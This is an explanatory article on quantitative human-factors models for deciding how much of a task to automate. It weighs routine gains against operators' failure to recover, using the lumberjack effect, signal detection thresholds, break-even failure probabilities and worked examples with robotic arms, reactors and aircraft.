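# Quantitative Models of When More Automation Pays: Routine Benefits Against the Cost of Failure

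## What is gained and what is risked when more of a task is automated?

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that a person would otherwise do, such as holding an aircraft at its altitude or regulating a chemical plant. Where mistakes are dangerous, a person usually supervises the automation and takes over if it fails. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long observed that automation tends to improve the routine performance of such systems but make the supervisor less able to take over. Quantitative models are meant to help designers weigh these two effects and decide how much of a task to automate.

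One example is the robotic arm on the International Space Station, which astronauts use to move heavy loads around the outside of the station. The arm is hard to steer by hand. Christopher Wickens, a psychologist at Colorado State University, points out that the operator has to combine three camera views, which takes a lot of training. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes experiments on a simplified simulation of the arm, which the operator can control in three ways. She can steer entirely by hand, steer with the help of an orange line on the screen that shows how far the arm has strayed from the planned path, or watch while an autopilot follows the line.

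When automation works correctly, the gains are better routine performance and workload relief. Routine performance is how well the person and the automation do the task together while the automation is working. For the arm, that is roughly how quickly the load arrives and how closely it keeps to the safe path. Workload relief is the reduction in the operator's mental or physical effort. An astronaut who no longer has to combine three camera views in her head can attend to something else.

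Neither gain is certain. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic early paper on the problem, was written mostly with process plants in mind. It cites a study in which a system performed worse with computer aid, because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well. It also cites work by Ephrath and Young, who found that people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they were busier. Automation seems to help most when there is a lot to do. Still, automation that gave no benefit would not stay in use for long.

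The risk lies in the failure response, which is how well and how fast the person notices, diagnoses and corrects an automation failure. The recovery failure probability is the chance that she does not correct the failure before harm occurs. Her response depends heavily on her situation awareness, which is her knowledge of what the system is doing, what that means and what will happen next.

Wickens counts software bugs and flat batteries as failures, but also automation that behaves unexpectedly because the user understood its logic differently. He puts the Boeing 737 Max crashes in this last category. In the arm simulation, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the orange line led into a table and the autopilot followed it. A failure rate that counts only broken parts would miss cases like this and would be too low.

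### Stages, levels and degree

Comparing designs requires a way to say that one involves more automation than another. In 2000 Wickens, Raja Parasuraman and Thomas Sheridan proposed a scheme that most of the later work uses. It divides a task into the four stages a person would go through: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Automation can help at any stage. The orange line belongs to the second stage, because it shows the operator what is happening but leaves her to choose an action and carry it out. The autopilot takes over the third and fourth stages.

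Within each stage there are levels, which reflect how much of the work the automation does there and how much authority it has. Wickens illustrates them with an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. At a low level of the assessment stages, the aid displays all the nearby traffic; at a high level, it displays only the aircraft most likely to be a threat. At a low level of the decision stage, it offers possible manoeuvres, say a climb or a left turn. At a high level it makes the choice, orders a climb, and in some designs carries it out. For the robotic arm, the scheme might look like this (the entries are hypothetical and do not describe the station's real equipment):

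| Stage | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Shows every camera view, with the clearest one highlighted | Shows only the view it rates as most useful |
| Analysing it | Draws the planned path | Draws the path and predicts a collision |
| Choosing an action | Suggests several routes | Settles on one route |
| Carrying it out | Moves the arm one step at a time, with the operator's consent | Moves the arm all the way unless the operator stops it |

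Stage and level together give the degree of automation. With everything else equal, a design has a higher degree if it reaches a later stage, or a higher level within the same stage. The degree is only a ranking. The autopilot ranks above the orange line, and the line above hand control, but this doesn't mean that the autopilot is twice as automated as the line or that the two steps are the same size. Some pairs of designs can't be ranked, such as a display that shows only the most threatening aircraft, which is at a high level of an early stage, and a list of possible manoeuvres, which is at a low level of a later one. The degree of automation is therefore hard to use in a formula, which needs numbers.

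Human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with their colleague Kaber that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

### Three routes to a poor recovery

Suppose the arm's autopilot has carried loads without a fault for months, and today someone has entered the wrong coordinates. To save the load, the astronaut has to notice that the arm is off course, understand what is wrong, and steer it clear by hand. More automation can make her worse at each of these steps.

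Monitoring suffers first. People check reliable automation less often than its possible failures warrant, which researchers call complacency. Bainbridge argues that nobody could do this job well, although the term suggests that the operator is at fault. She cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is out of order. In the arm simulation, the warning of nearby hazards failed along with the guidance. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem either, because they can copy down readings without taking them in.

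The early cases come from aviation. The first example in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias* is the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet in the Florida Everglades, which Wickens attributes to over-reliance on the autopilot. The crew were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the aircraft had begun to descend. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller may also hide a fault by correcting for it, so that nobody notices the trend until it is beyond control. Two years after that warning, a China Airlines jet lost thrust in one engine, and its autopilot compensated for a while before the aircraft rolled over and dived. Wickens uses that accident as an example of a crew failing to monitor the engines.

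An operator who does notice the failure may still not understand it. People remember what they have done themselves better than what they have watched, which psychologists call the generation effect. An astronaut who has steered the arm for ten minutes knows where it is, how it got there and what she meant to do next, but one who has watched the autopilot may know very little of this. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They built up a set of predictions and decisions they could use, more than a set of readings. An operator who has to take over from automation in a few seconds has none of this and must act on minimal information. The problem is worse if the automation gives no sign of what it is doing or why.

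*Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, requires that users have an active role through meaningful tasks at every level of automation. Its reason is that people cannot stay aware of a system passively.

Automation can also erode operators' skills. Bainbridge describes how an experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with very few actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Manual skills fade without use, especially the fine judgement of timing and force, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. If the process starts to swing after the operator takes over, it is hard to tell whether the fault is in the system or in their own handling. The operator is also taking over because something has gone wrong, which is when the job calls for more skill than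 usual. Knowledge of how the process works fades in a similar way. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills. She therefore thought that the most successful automated systems, where people hardly ever need to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

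An operator's attention can lapse within an hour, and they can lose track of the system's state even sooner, but skills take months or years to fade. Researchers can therefore observe the first two effects in an afternoon experiment but will mostly miss the third, so laboratory results may understate how badly long-serving supervisors would cope.

Bainbridge's argument has recently reappeared in writing about AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects studies in which sustained AI use was associated with fading skills and reduced vigilance. Experts over-rely on AI too, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer has an agent write code in an unfamiliar language. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) raises essentially the same problem as the logbook, since a user can keep prompting and approving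 while giving only superficial attention to the details that need human judgement.

### The lumberjack effect

Bainbridge mainly compared automated control with manual control, while Wickens and his colleagues compared degrees of automation. They claim that, across designs, a higher degree of automation tends to improve routine performance but worsen the response to failures. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The effect does not require more automated designs to fail more often, only that things go worse when they do fail.

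The arm simulation shows the pattern on a small scale. Participants practised for several hours with guidance that was always right, then flew seven trials, with wrong coordinates only in the last. Wickens reports that the autopilot gave the best performance on the good trials and the worst on the bad one. The orange line improved on hand control and did little harm when it was wrong. If that held generally, a designer could get some of the benefit of automation with almost no loss when it fails. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) applies the idea outside aerospace, in a general account of how people work with automated processes.

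Performance drops most the first time the automation fails, because the operator has seen it succeed repeatedly and has no reason to expect a failure. Researchers call a rare failure that the operator does not expect at all a black swan failure. Better automation makes such failures rarer and therefore more surprising.

It may be possible to reduce the harm from a failure without automating less. In a second set of experiments that Wickens describes, people with experience of air traffic control used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a run of good advice, it made a recommendation that would have sent an aircraft into the path of another. Half of the participants had an extra display of the aircraft's heights, which let them see what the advice would lead to, and they coped with this first failure much better than the rest. Wickens adds that the full experiment remains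 to be done, because nobody tested what happens when a less automated aid fails. But the result suggests that the harm from a failure at a given degree of automation depends partly on what the operator can see.

### Putting both sides into one sum

A designer who accepts all this still has to choose. The usual tool is expected value, the sum of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Take some invented numbers for the arm. Counting hand control as zero, suppose that a move under autopilot is worth 10 units in time and effort saved if it ends without a collision, and that a collision costs 2,000. Suppose also that the autopilot goes wrong once in 100 moves, and that the astronaut fails to correct it in one case out of ten. A collision then happens once in 1,000 moves, and the expected value of a move is

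0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 2,000 = 7.99.

On average the autopilot pays. Now let the astronaut grow complacent and out of practice, so that she misses six failures out of ten. The chance of a collision rises to 6 in 1,000, and the sum becomes

0.994 × 10 − 0.006 × 2,000 = −2.06.

The autopilot has gone from a gain to a loss because the person monitoring it has changed, even though it is as reliable as before. A guidance line with the same failure rate that saved only 6 units per move, but with which she still missed just one failure in ten, would be worth about 4 and would now be the better choice.

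The calculation is easy once the numbers are known, but the probability of recovery failure is hard to estimate. If the lumberjack effect is right, that probability also changes with how much of the task the designer automates. The models therefore have to determine how much to automate given how often the automation fails and how much harm a failure does when the person may or may not catch it.

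## When should automation rather than a person respond to a failure?

A designer deciding how much to automate can start with the narrower choice of whether a person or an automatic system should respond to a failure. Suppose a chemical reactor occasionally overheats, and either the operator or an automatic shutdown system has to notice and shut it down in time. The overheating is a failure of the equipment rather than the automation, although a shutdown system that does nothing while the reactor overheats has also failed.

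Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed giving the job to whichever of the two has the better expected value. Their method needs the probability that each one misses a real failure and the probability that each one raises a false alarm. The other inputs are the same whoever does the job. They are the prior probability of a failure, meaning the chance that one is present before anyone has looked at the evidence, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. They also discuss other criteria, which a designer might prefer if the worst losses are extreme.

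### Deriving the rule

Anyone with these inputs can reconstruct a rule in a few steps. Call the person or the automation the agent. If a failure is present, the agent either catches it or misses it. If there is no failure, the agent either leaves the system alone or raises a false alarm. Let p be the prior probability of a failure, M the share of real failures that the agent misses, and F the share of normal cases in which the agent responds anyway. The four outcomes then have these probabilities:

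- a failure caught: p × (1 − M)
- a failure missed: p × M
- a normal case left alone: (1 − p) × (1 − F)
- a false alarm: (1 − p) × F

The expected value follows from these as it did for the robotic arm, but there is a shortcut, because a perfect operator and a perfect machine would earn exactly the same, so only their errors can make a difference. Let the cost of a miss be the whole difference between missing a failure and catching it, and the cost of a false alarm the whole difference between a false alarm and leaving the system alone. The benefits of right decisions are then already inside the two costs, and an agent's expected cost per case is

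p × M × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × F × cost of a false alarm.

An agent with fewer misses and fewer false alarms wins at any value of p. The choice is harder when the automation misses less but raises more false alarms. Setting the two expected costs equal gives the odds of failure at which the designer should switch:

p / (1 − p) = (extra false alarms × cost of a false alarm) / (misses avoided × cost of a miss).

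Above these odds the automation is cheaper, and below them the person is.

Some invented numbers show how this works. The reactor runs in batches. A missed failure costs 10,000, and a needless shutdown costs 50.

| | Operator | Shutdown system |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 20% | 5% |
| False alarms | 1% | 3% |
| Expected cost per batch if 1 in 1,000 overheats | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Expected cost per batch if 1 in 2,000 overheats | 1.50 | 1.75 |

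For the operator at 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is 0.001 × 0.20 × 10,000 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 50, or about 2.50. Automation is cheaper than the operator at that rate, but no longer when failures are half as common. The two cost the same when the odds of overheating are (0.02 × 50) / (0.15 × 10,000), or 1 to 1,500. If fewer than about one batch in 16,000 overheats, it would be cheaper still to have nobody watching, because the operator's false alarms cost more than the failures she prevents.

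The answer is quite sensitive to the inputs. If the operator misses 10% of failures rather than 20%, the switch moves to odds of 1 to 500. If a miss costs 100,000, it moves to 1 to 15,000. The prior probability is also hard to judge. Sheridan and Nadler (2006) note in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* that people estimate proportions fairly well except near 0 and 1, and that they tend to treat one in 100,000 and one in 100 million as much the same. The estimate should therefore come from records where they exist. A wrong choice close to the switch costs little, for example 0.25 per batch at 1 in 2,000.

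The rule also gives no special weight to human authority. An operator who correctly diagnoses the fault after the vessel has burst counts as having missed it, so her miss rate rises as the time available gets shorter. In *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) use probability theory to analyse when a machine should take over authority without a human's instruction. They argue that the usual principle that humans must have final authority over automation is right in some contexts and wrong in others.

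### Trading misses for false alarms

So far the miss and false-alarm rates have been fixed, but a designer can usually change them. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, describes how. An agent receives noisy evidence, such as a temperature reading, and responds if it passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The agent's sensitivity, written d′, is how well it can tell failures from normal cases, whatever the threshold. It is the distance between the average evidence in the two conditions, in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 the agent is guessing, and at 5 it is nearly perfect.

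Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula for the best threshold. In the costs used above, an agent should respond when the evidence is at least

((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

times as likely to occur with a failure as without one. For the reactor at 1 in 2,000, this comes to about 10. If both kinds of evidence follow bell curves with the same spread, the operator's error rates imply that she responds at a ratio of about 10.5, which is nearly ideal. Those of the shutdown system imply a ratio of only 1.5, so it responds far too readily.

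The operator was therefore cheaper at that failure rate only because the shutdown system's threshold was badly set. The system's sensitivity is higher than hers, about 3.5 against 3.2. With the best threshold, it would miss about 13% of failures, raise false alarms in 0.8% of normal batches, and cost 1.06 per batch against her 1.50. Under these assumptions, the more sensitive agent is always at least as cheap if its threshold is set correctly, and the prior probability of failure mainly affects where to set it. An analyst who takes the error rates as given may reject a good machine because of a bad setting.

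### Why most alarms are false

Consider 100,000 batches, of which 100 overheat. The shutdown system as first described catches 95 of these. It also responds to 3% of the 99,900 normal batches, which is 2,997 false alarms. About 97% of its alarms are false, even though it classifies about 97% of batches correctly. At the same miss rate, most of its alarms would be real only if it raised false alarms on fewer than one in 1,000 normal batches. The cause is the low base rate, or prior probability, of overheating. When hazards are rare, even a small error rate among the many normal cases can produce more false alarms than real ones.

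Designers often knowingly make the problem worse by setting the alarm threshold low, because they assume that misses are worse than false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, report that in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft, well over half of the alarms may be false. People respond to such alarms late or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. If a system misses too much, operators can't rely on its silence and have to keep checking the raw data themselves.

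To compare the two problems, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots hold a cursor on a target with a joystick while they watched a traffic display for conflicts with the help of an imperfect alert. In one experiment the alert made equal numbers of misses and false alarms. In another it had a lower threshold and made about four false alarms for every miss. With the lower threshold, the pilots complied with the alert less, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the joystick task. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that some extra false alarms are justified. However, about half of the aircraft in these experiments were on a conflicting course, so most alarms were true even at the lower threshold. The result may not carry over to a reactor where 97% of alarms are false.

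### When a person checks the alarm

The rule above assumes that either the person or the machine acts alone, but often an automated monitor raises an alarm and a person then decides what to do. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement for settings such as flight decks and power plant control rooms. They treated the person and the monitor as two detectors with noisy, partly overlapping evidence. Designers usually choose the alarm threshold that gives the monitor the best detection and false-alarm rates on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best one for the pair.

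The reactor example shows why. Suppose the shutdown system now only raises an alarm, and the operator checks every alarm and nothing else. Suppose also that her evidence is independent of the machine's, and that she always picks her best threshold once the alarm has sounded. If one batch in 1,000 overheats, the expected costs per batch are as follows.

| Setting of the monitor | Misses | False alarms | Cost if it acts alone | Cost if the operator checks its alarms |
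|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the monitor alone | 9.6% | 1.3% | 1.62 | 1.18 |
| As first described | 5% | 3% | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| Looser | 3% | 5% | 2.80 | 0.82 |

Of the three settings, the one that is best for the monitor alone is the worst for the monitor and operator together. The operator can reject a false alarm, but under this arrangement she never sees a failure that the monitor misses, so the pair does better when the monitor alarms more readily.

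However, this calculation assumes she has unlimited time. The looser setting produces about 50 false alarms for every real one, and an operator with other work to do will not check them all carefully. According to Wickens and Colcombe, Sorkin and Woods showed that the pair may outperform the person alone only when the monitor's false-alarm rate is fairly low. The best setting for the pair therefore depends on how busy the operator is, and Sorkin and Woods expected large gains from adjusting the monitor to the operator's workload.

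The operator should also accept weaker evidence of a failure after an alarm than she would without one, because a failure is more likely to have occurred when the alarm sounds. If she keeps her old habits, missing 20% of failures and wrongly confirming 1% of false alarms, the pair at the middle setting misses 24% of failures and costs 2.41, which is more than the shutdown system costs by itself.

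Meyer and Kuchar studied the same problem in general, for a person who looks at the evidence in every case and also receives a yes-or-no signal from an aid. They calculated the highest sensitivity the pair could reach. If the person has a sensitivity of 1, the pair can reach 1.08 with an aid of sensitivity 0.5, about 1.3 with an aid of 1, and 2.06 with an aid of 2. Combining them helps most when they are about equally sensitive. When their sensitivities differ greatly, the possible gain is tiny, and a person who trusts the aid slightly too much or too little can easily do worse than the better of the two alone. These figures are probably optimistic, since they assume that the person and the aid have independent information, and both may be relying on the same faulty sensor.

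The analysis in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) implies that users who cannot tell when an aid is likely to be wrong would do better to always accept its advice or always ignore it than to weigh it. This does not apply to the operator in the table, because she has her own evidence about which alarms are false.

### How well people use an aid

Real operators may not set their thresholds correctly. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017), 113 people in three experiments judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, sometimes with an aid that they knew to be right 93% of the time. They were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% of the time with the aid, so they would have done better still by always copying its answer.

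Bartlett and McCarley compared the participants' performance with seven models of how a person and an aid might combine their judgements. Each model predicts the pair's sensitivity from the person's sensitivity and the aid's sensitivity. The last column shows how far each prediction was from the observed result in the pooled data from the experiments.

| Model | How the pair decides | Predicted minus observed d′ |
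|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both sets of evidence, giving more weight to the better judge | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages both sets of evidence equally | +0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | The person shifts her threshold by the right amount after each answer from the aid | +0.69 |
| Either one is enough | Reports a signal if the person or the aid does | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Always follows the better judge | +0.29 |
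| Probability matching | Follows the aid in 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles disagreements at random | −0.27 |

Only the coin flip did clearly worse than the participants. Probability matching came closest to their performance, but they were probably not using it, because it predicts that the aid's answers would influence them much more than they did. Bartlett and McCarley think it more likely that people shifted their thresholds in the right direction after each answer from the aid, but only about half as far as they should have. A model in which each person defers to the aid at a fixed rate fitted the data equally well, but Bartlett and McCarley found it less plausible because the rate had to vary almost at random from person to person.

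The obvious remedies did not help much. In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, but people seem to have ignored the number. Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley later varied how the aid displayed its advice, and this had no effect either.

Other experiments suggest that the inefficiency extends beyond the dot task. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicates it in security screening, and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports it when people compare faces. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that two people working together combine their judgements much more efficiently than a person and an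 aid do. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) found that people used an aid almost optimally when its accuracy was close to chance, but very inefficiently when it was reliable.

McCarley intends these benchmarks for cost-benefit analysis, and Bartlett and McCarley suggest probability matching as a rough way to predict how well an aided operator will perform. For the reactor at 1 in 1,000, with the shutdown system as first described and an operator who now watches every batch, probability matching predicts a cost of 2.01, about the same as when the system acts alone. The fall to 0.88 in the earlier table depends on an operator who uses the alarm far better than McCarley's participants used theirs. This prediction is only a rough guide, because in the dot experiments both colours were about equally common and people learned after every image whether they had been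 right. Reactor operators see few real failures and have little chance to learn from them.

Participants in the dot task relied on automation too little, whereas complacent operators rely on it too much. These findings are compatible because the participants looked at every image and knew when they disagreed with the aid, but a complacent operator has stopped looking and may never notice a reason to disagree. Sheridan and Nadler describe an experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman in which air traffic controllers used an aid that predicted conflicts up to eight minutes ahead. In one scenario, the aid did not flag a conflict because it had no information about a pilot's intention to change course. The controllers noticed this conflict very late or not at all, and those who missed it had looked at the radar less than when they faced the same scenario without the aid.

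A miss rate measured while the operator works alone may therefore be badly wrong once she is backing up a machine. Suppose the reactor's shutdown system misses 5% of failures and the operator, working alone, misses 20%. If their misses were independent, only 1% of failures would get past both. If she watches less because the system is there, and catches only one in five of the failures it misses, 4% would get past both.

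## How is the best degree of automation calculated?

A designer who has decided to automate a task still has to decide how much of it. Wickens and his colleagues state the rule in words: weigh the benefits of automation that works against the true cost of a failure multiplied by its probability. The formula below puts the rule into symbols. It is an illustration and not a published model. If p is the probability that the automation fails on a given task, the net value of a design per task, compared with doing the task by hand, is

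The best degree of automation is the one with the highest expected value, which is (1 − p) × (routine gain + workload relief) − p × (recovery failure probability × cost of an unrecovered failure + cost of recovering), where p is the probability that the automation fails.

The first part is the gain when the automation works, and the second is the average cost of a failure. If the automation prevents accidents that people would cause by hand, that benefit is part of the routine gain. The cost of recovering is the time and output lost in dealing with a failure, and the formula includes it for every failure, whether or not the person succeeds. The earlier sum for the robotic arm came out slightly higher because it counted the gain on every move that ended without a collision. Under this formula, the autopilot with an alert astronaut is worth 7.90 units per move instead of 7.99.

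The designer estimates the formula's terms separately for each design and picks the one with the highest net value. The degree of automation is only a ranking, and it does not enter the formula as a number. The method therefore also works for pairs of designs that the ranking can't order. But it compares only the designs on the list, so the designer could miss a better one between two of them.

### The break-even failure probability

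Suppose that two designs fail equally often. The one with the higher degree of automation adds some gain when it works and some loss when it fails. The step up pays if

(1 − p) × added gain > p × added loss per failure,

and the two sides are equal when

p = added gain / (added gain + added loss per failure).

This is the break-even failure probability, below which the higher degree of automation is better.

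Suppose the step up adds 3 dollars per task and raises the probability that recovery fails from 10% to 40%, without changing the cost of recovering. If an unrecovered failure costs 10,000 dollars, the added expected loss per failure is 0.30 × 10,000, or 3,000 dollars. The break-even failure probability is then 3 / 3,003, or 1 in 1,001. If an unrecovered failure costs 1 million dollars, the break-even probability is 3 / 300,003, or about 1 in 100,000.

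When the loss is this much larger than the gain, the break-even failure rate is very nearly the added gain divided by the added loss, so a designer who misjudges the cost of an accident by a factor of ten will misjudge that rate by a factor of ten too. The rise in recovery failures matters just as much. If they rose from 10% to 20% instead of to 40%, the break-even failure rate in the cheaper case would move from 1 in 1,001 to 1 in 334.

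To see how the best choice changes, suppose the lower degree of automation gains $5 per task over hand control and the higher degree gains $8. An unrecovered failure costs $10,000, and the cost of recovering is small enough to ignore. The net values in dollars per task are as follows.

| Automation fails | Hand control | Lower degree | Higher degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | 0 | −5.05 | −32.08 |
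| 1 time in 500 | 0 | 2.99 | −0.02 |
| 1 time in 1,001 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 time in 2,000 | 0 | 4.50 | 6.00 |

As the automation becomes more reliable, the best choice moves from hand control to the lower degree of automation and then to the higher one. At a failure rate of 1 in 500, a designer who compared only the higher degree with hand control would see no reason to automate, although the lower degree is worth about 3 dollars per task.

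### Putting time and workload in one unit

The formula adds routine gain to workload relief, so both have to be in the same unit. This is harder than it looks, because the design that saves the most time may not be the one that saves the most effort. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a computer simulation that he and two colleagues made of an emergency at a nuclear power plant, in which a tube in a steam generator ruptures. They compared three neighbouring levels on a ten-level scale of automation:

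- Level 5: the computer acts only if the operator approves.
- Level 6: the computer acts unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time.
- Level 7: the computer acts and then informs the operator.

Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to complete the procedure, but level 7 gave the lowest mental workload. Choosing the best level overall requires deciding how many seconds of delay a given reduction in workload is worth. The formula includes this decision implicitly because it adds time and workload together.

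The best level of automation can also change in the middle of a task. Inagaki analysed who should decide whether to abort a takeoff when an alarm reports an engine failure. The pilots have a second or two to decide, and the standard rule is to abort only below a certain speed, called V1. The alarm may be false, the pilot may misread the situation or hesitate, and a late decision can be as bad as a wrong one. Inagaki compared the expected losses and showed that the pilot should have the authority to decide while the aircraft is far below V1, but the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. Between those points, it depends on the circumstances. A single net value for the whole takeoff would therefore average over moments when different degrees of automation are best.

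### Counting each effect once

Loss of situation awareness, which researchers often list among the drawbacks of automation, should not get its own term in the calculation. It matters here mainly because an operator who has lost track of the system is less likely to recover from a failure, and the recovery failure probability already includes that. A separate term would count the same harm twice. Suppose an analyst subtracts another 1 dollar per task for lost awareness in the 10,000-dollar example. The break-even failure rate then falls from 1 in 1,001 to about 1 in 1,500. If the automation fails once in 1,200 tasks, the analyst will reject the higher degree of automation, although it is better by about 50 cents per task. Complacency and fading skills also make recovery less likely, so they belong in the recovery failure probability too.

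Awareness deserves separate credit if it is useful while the automation is working, for example if it helps the operator plan the next job. That benefit is part of the routine gain. Wickens reports that, in the air traffic control experiments, the extra display of aircraft heights improved controllers' awareness, slightly improved their routine performance, and greatly reduced the harm from the first failure. An analyst should enter the routine improvement and the reduction in harm in the formula, and treat better awareness as the likely explanation for both.

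A score on an awareness test also cannot replace the recovery failure probability. Wickens describes the loss of awareness at higher degrees of automation as weak but statistically significant, and warns that the correlation does not prove causation. Two designs might leave operators equally aware but give them very different amounts of time to act.

Designers can make a similar mistake by counting workload relief twice. If automation saves an operator ten minutes and the designer counts the extra work she does in that time as routine gain, the designer can't count those minutes again as relief. Apart from making her less tired, spare attention is worth little if she has no use for it. If she does have a use for it, she will probably watch the automation less. For example, the crew of the Eastern Air Lines flight that crashed in the Everglades were busy with an indicator light while the autopilot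 flew.

The calculation therefore has to include both the gain and the risk from spare attention. Suppose an operator uses her free time for a second job worth 2 dollars per task, and the distraction raises her recovery failure probability from 40% to 50%. If an accident costs 10,000 dollars, the second job adds 1,000 dollars to the expected loss from each automation failure, so it pays only if the automation fails less than once in about 500 tasks. An analyst who leaves the recovery term at 40% will find the second job worthwhile at almost any failure rate.

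### When it is rational to leave an aid off

The models so far assume that the operator always uses the automation. But many aids are optional, and using them takes effort. In *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction*, Kirlik (1993) argued that people can be right to leave an aid off even if it is technically sound. He had described the experiment behind this argument in a NASA report, *Acquisition and Production of Skilled Behavior in Dynamic Decision-Making Tasks* (Kirlik, 1991).

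Five people each flew a simulated scout helicopter, which had an autopilot, while typing commands to four other helicopters. Two of them used the autopilot almost all the time, one hardly used it, and two switched back and forth for reasons unrelated to typing. The experimenters had expected people to fly by hand and switch on the autopilot whenever they had to type, because a good pilot could fly faster by hand and use less fuel.

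The likely explanation is that the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds to set up, while most typing sessions lasted only 5 to 15 seconds. Some commands were also urgent, and the pilot could lose one of the other helicopters by delaying.

Kirlik tested this explanation with a Markov decision process, a model in which a system changes state at random times and yields a reward that depends on its state and the action chosen. His model had four states, since the pilot is either flying by hand or using the autopilot, and either has to type or does not. Using the autopilot yields a reward of 1 unit per second. Flying by hand yields more or less than this, depending on the pilot's skill, but nothing while she types, because the helicopter coasts to a stop. Typing sessions last 10 seconds on average, with 40 seconds between them, and switching the autopilot off takes 1 second.

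A rough version of the sum shows how the result comes about. Take a pilot who flies 40% better than the autopilot. If she always flies by hand, she earns 1.4 units for 40 of every 50 seconds, or 1.12 per second. If she uses the autopilot only for typing, and it takes 1 second to set up, each cycle lasts 52 seconds and she earns

(40 × 1.4 + 10 × 1) / 52 = 1.27.

If the automation takes 8 seconds to set up, each cycle lasts 59 seconds, and the pilot earns about 1.12 per second, the same as if she never used it. In Kirlik's full model, the best strategy switches at about 7 seconds. He estimates that 6 extra seconds of setup would reduce such a pilot's performance by about 15%.

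These figures assume that a delay in typing does no harm. If each second of delay carries a penalty of 5 units, using the autopilot only for typing can be the best policy only if setting it up takes about a second or less. A pilot who flies no better than the autopilot should leave it on all the time. When typing is urgent and the autopilot is slow to set up, the best policy is nearly always to use one mode throughout, as three of the five people did.

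Kirlik could not measure the penalty for delay precisely, and he presents the model as describing what a well-adapted pilot would do, not how these five decided. Still, it shows that a designer estimating the routine gain has to subtract the effort of switching the aid on and off as people will actually use it, which a test with the aid always on leaves out. If no gain remains, the aid is not worth using even if it never fails.

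### When the automation and the user want different things

The break-even formula assumes that both designs fail equally often. But having the software recommend an action, instead of only analysing information, may raise the failure rate even if the software makes no more mistakes. Wickens and his colleagues explain why with a medical example. A diagnosis eventually turns out to be right or wrong, but the choice of treatment also depends on how bad it would be to treat a healthy patient or leave a sick one untreated, and the aid may weigh these harms differently from the doctor or the patient.

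Suppose an aid's designers think leaving the illness untreated is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. The aid will then recommend surgery whenever the chance of illness is above 10%. A patient who thinks leaving it untreated is only three times as bad should want surgery only above 25%. If the chance is 15%, the aid's recommendation is wrong from the patient's point of view, even if the patient accepts that estimate. A test of the aid's diagnostic accuracy would not detect this problem.

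A conflict of this kind usually costs much less than an accident, and the user can often overrule the aid. It therefore makes sense to treat it as a separate kind of failure, with its own probability, recovery failure probability and costs, and to add its expected loss to the others. Failures that cost little can still matter if they are frequent. If one recommendation in 50 conflicts with the user's values, and overruling it takes 20 dollars' worth of her time, the cost is 40 cents per task on average, out of the 3 dollars that the step up in automation was supposed to gain. If the automation acts on its own recommendation, the user may not be able to overrule it in time, and each conflict will cost more.

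### How better automation can make recovery worse

The most doubtful assumption in the formula is that a designer can change the failure rate and leave the recovery failure probability alone. Suppose that a new version of the automation fails once in 2,000 tasks instead of once in 1,000. The operator now sees fewer failures, and her recovery failure probability rises from 20% to 50%. The chance of an unrecovered failure goes from

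0.001 × 0.20 = 2 in 10,000

to

0.0005 × 0.50 = 2.5 in 10,000.

If each one costs 10,000 dollars, the expected loss rises from 2.00 to 2.50 dollars per task, even though the automation is twice as reliable.

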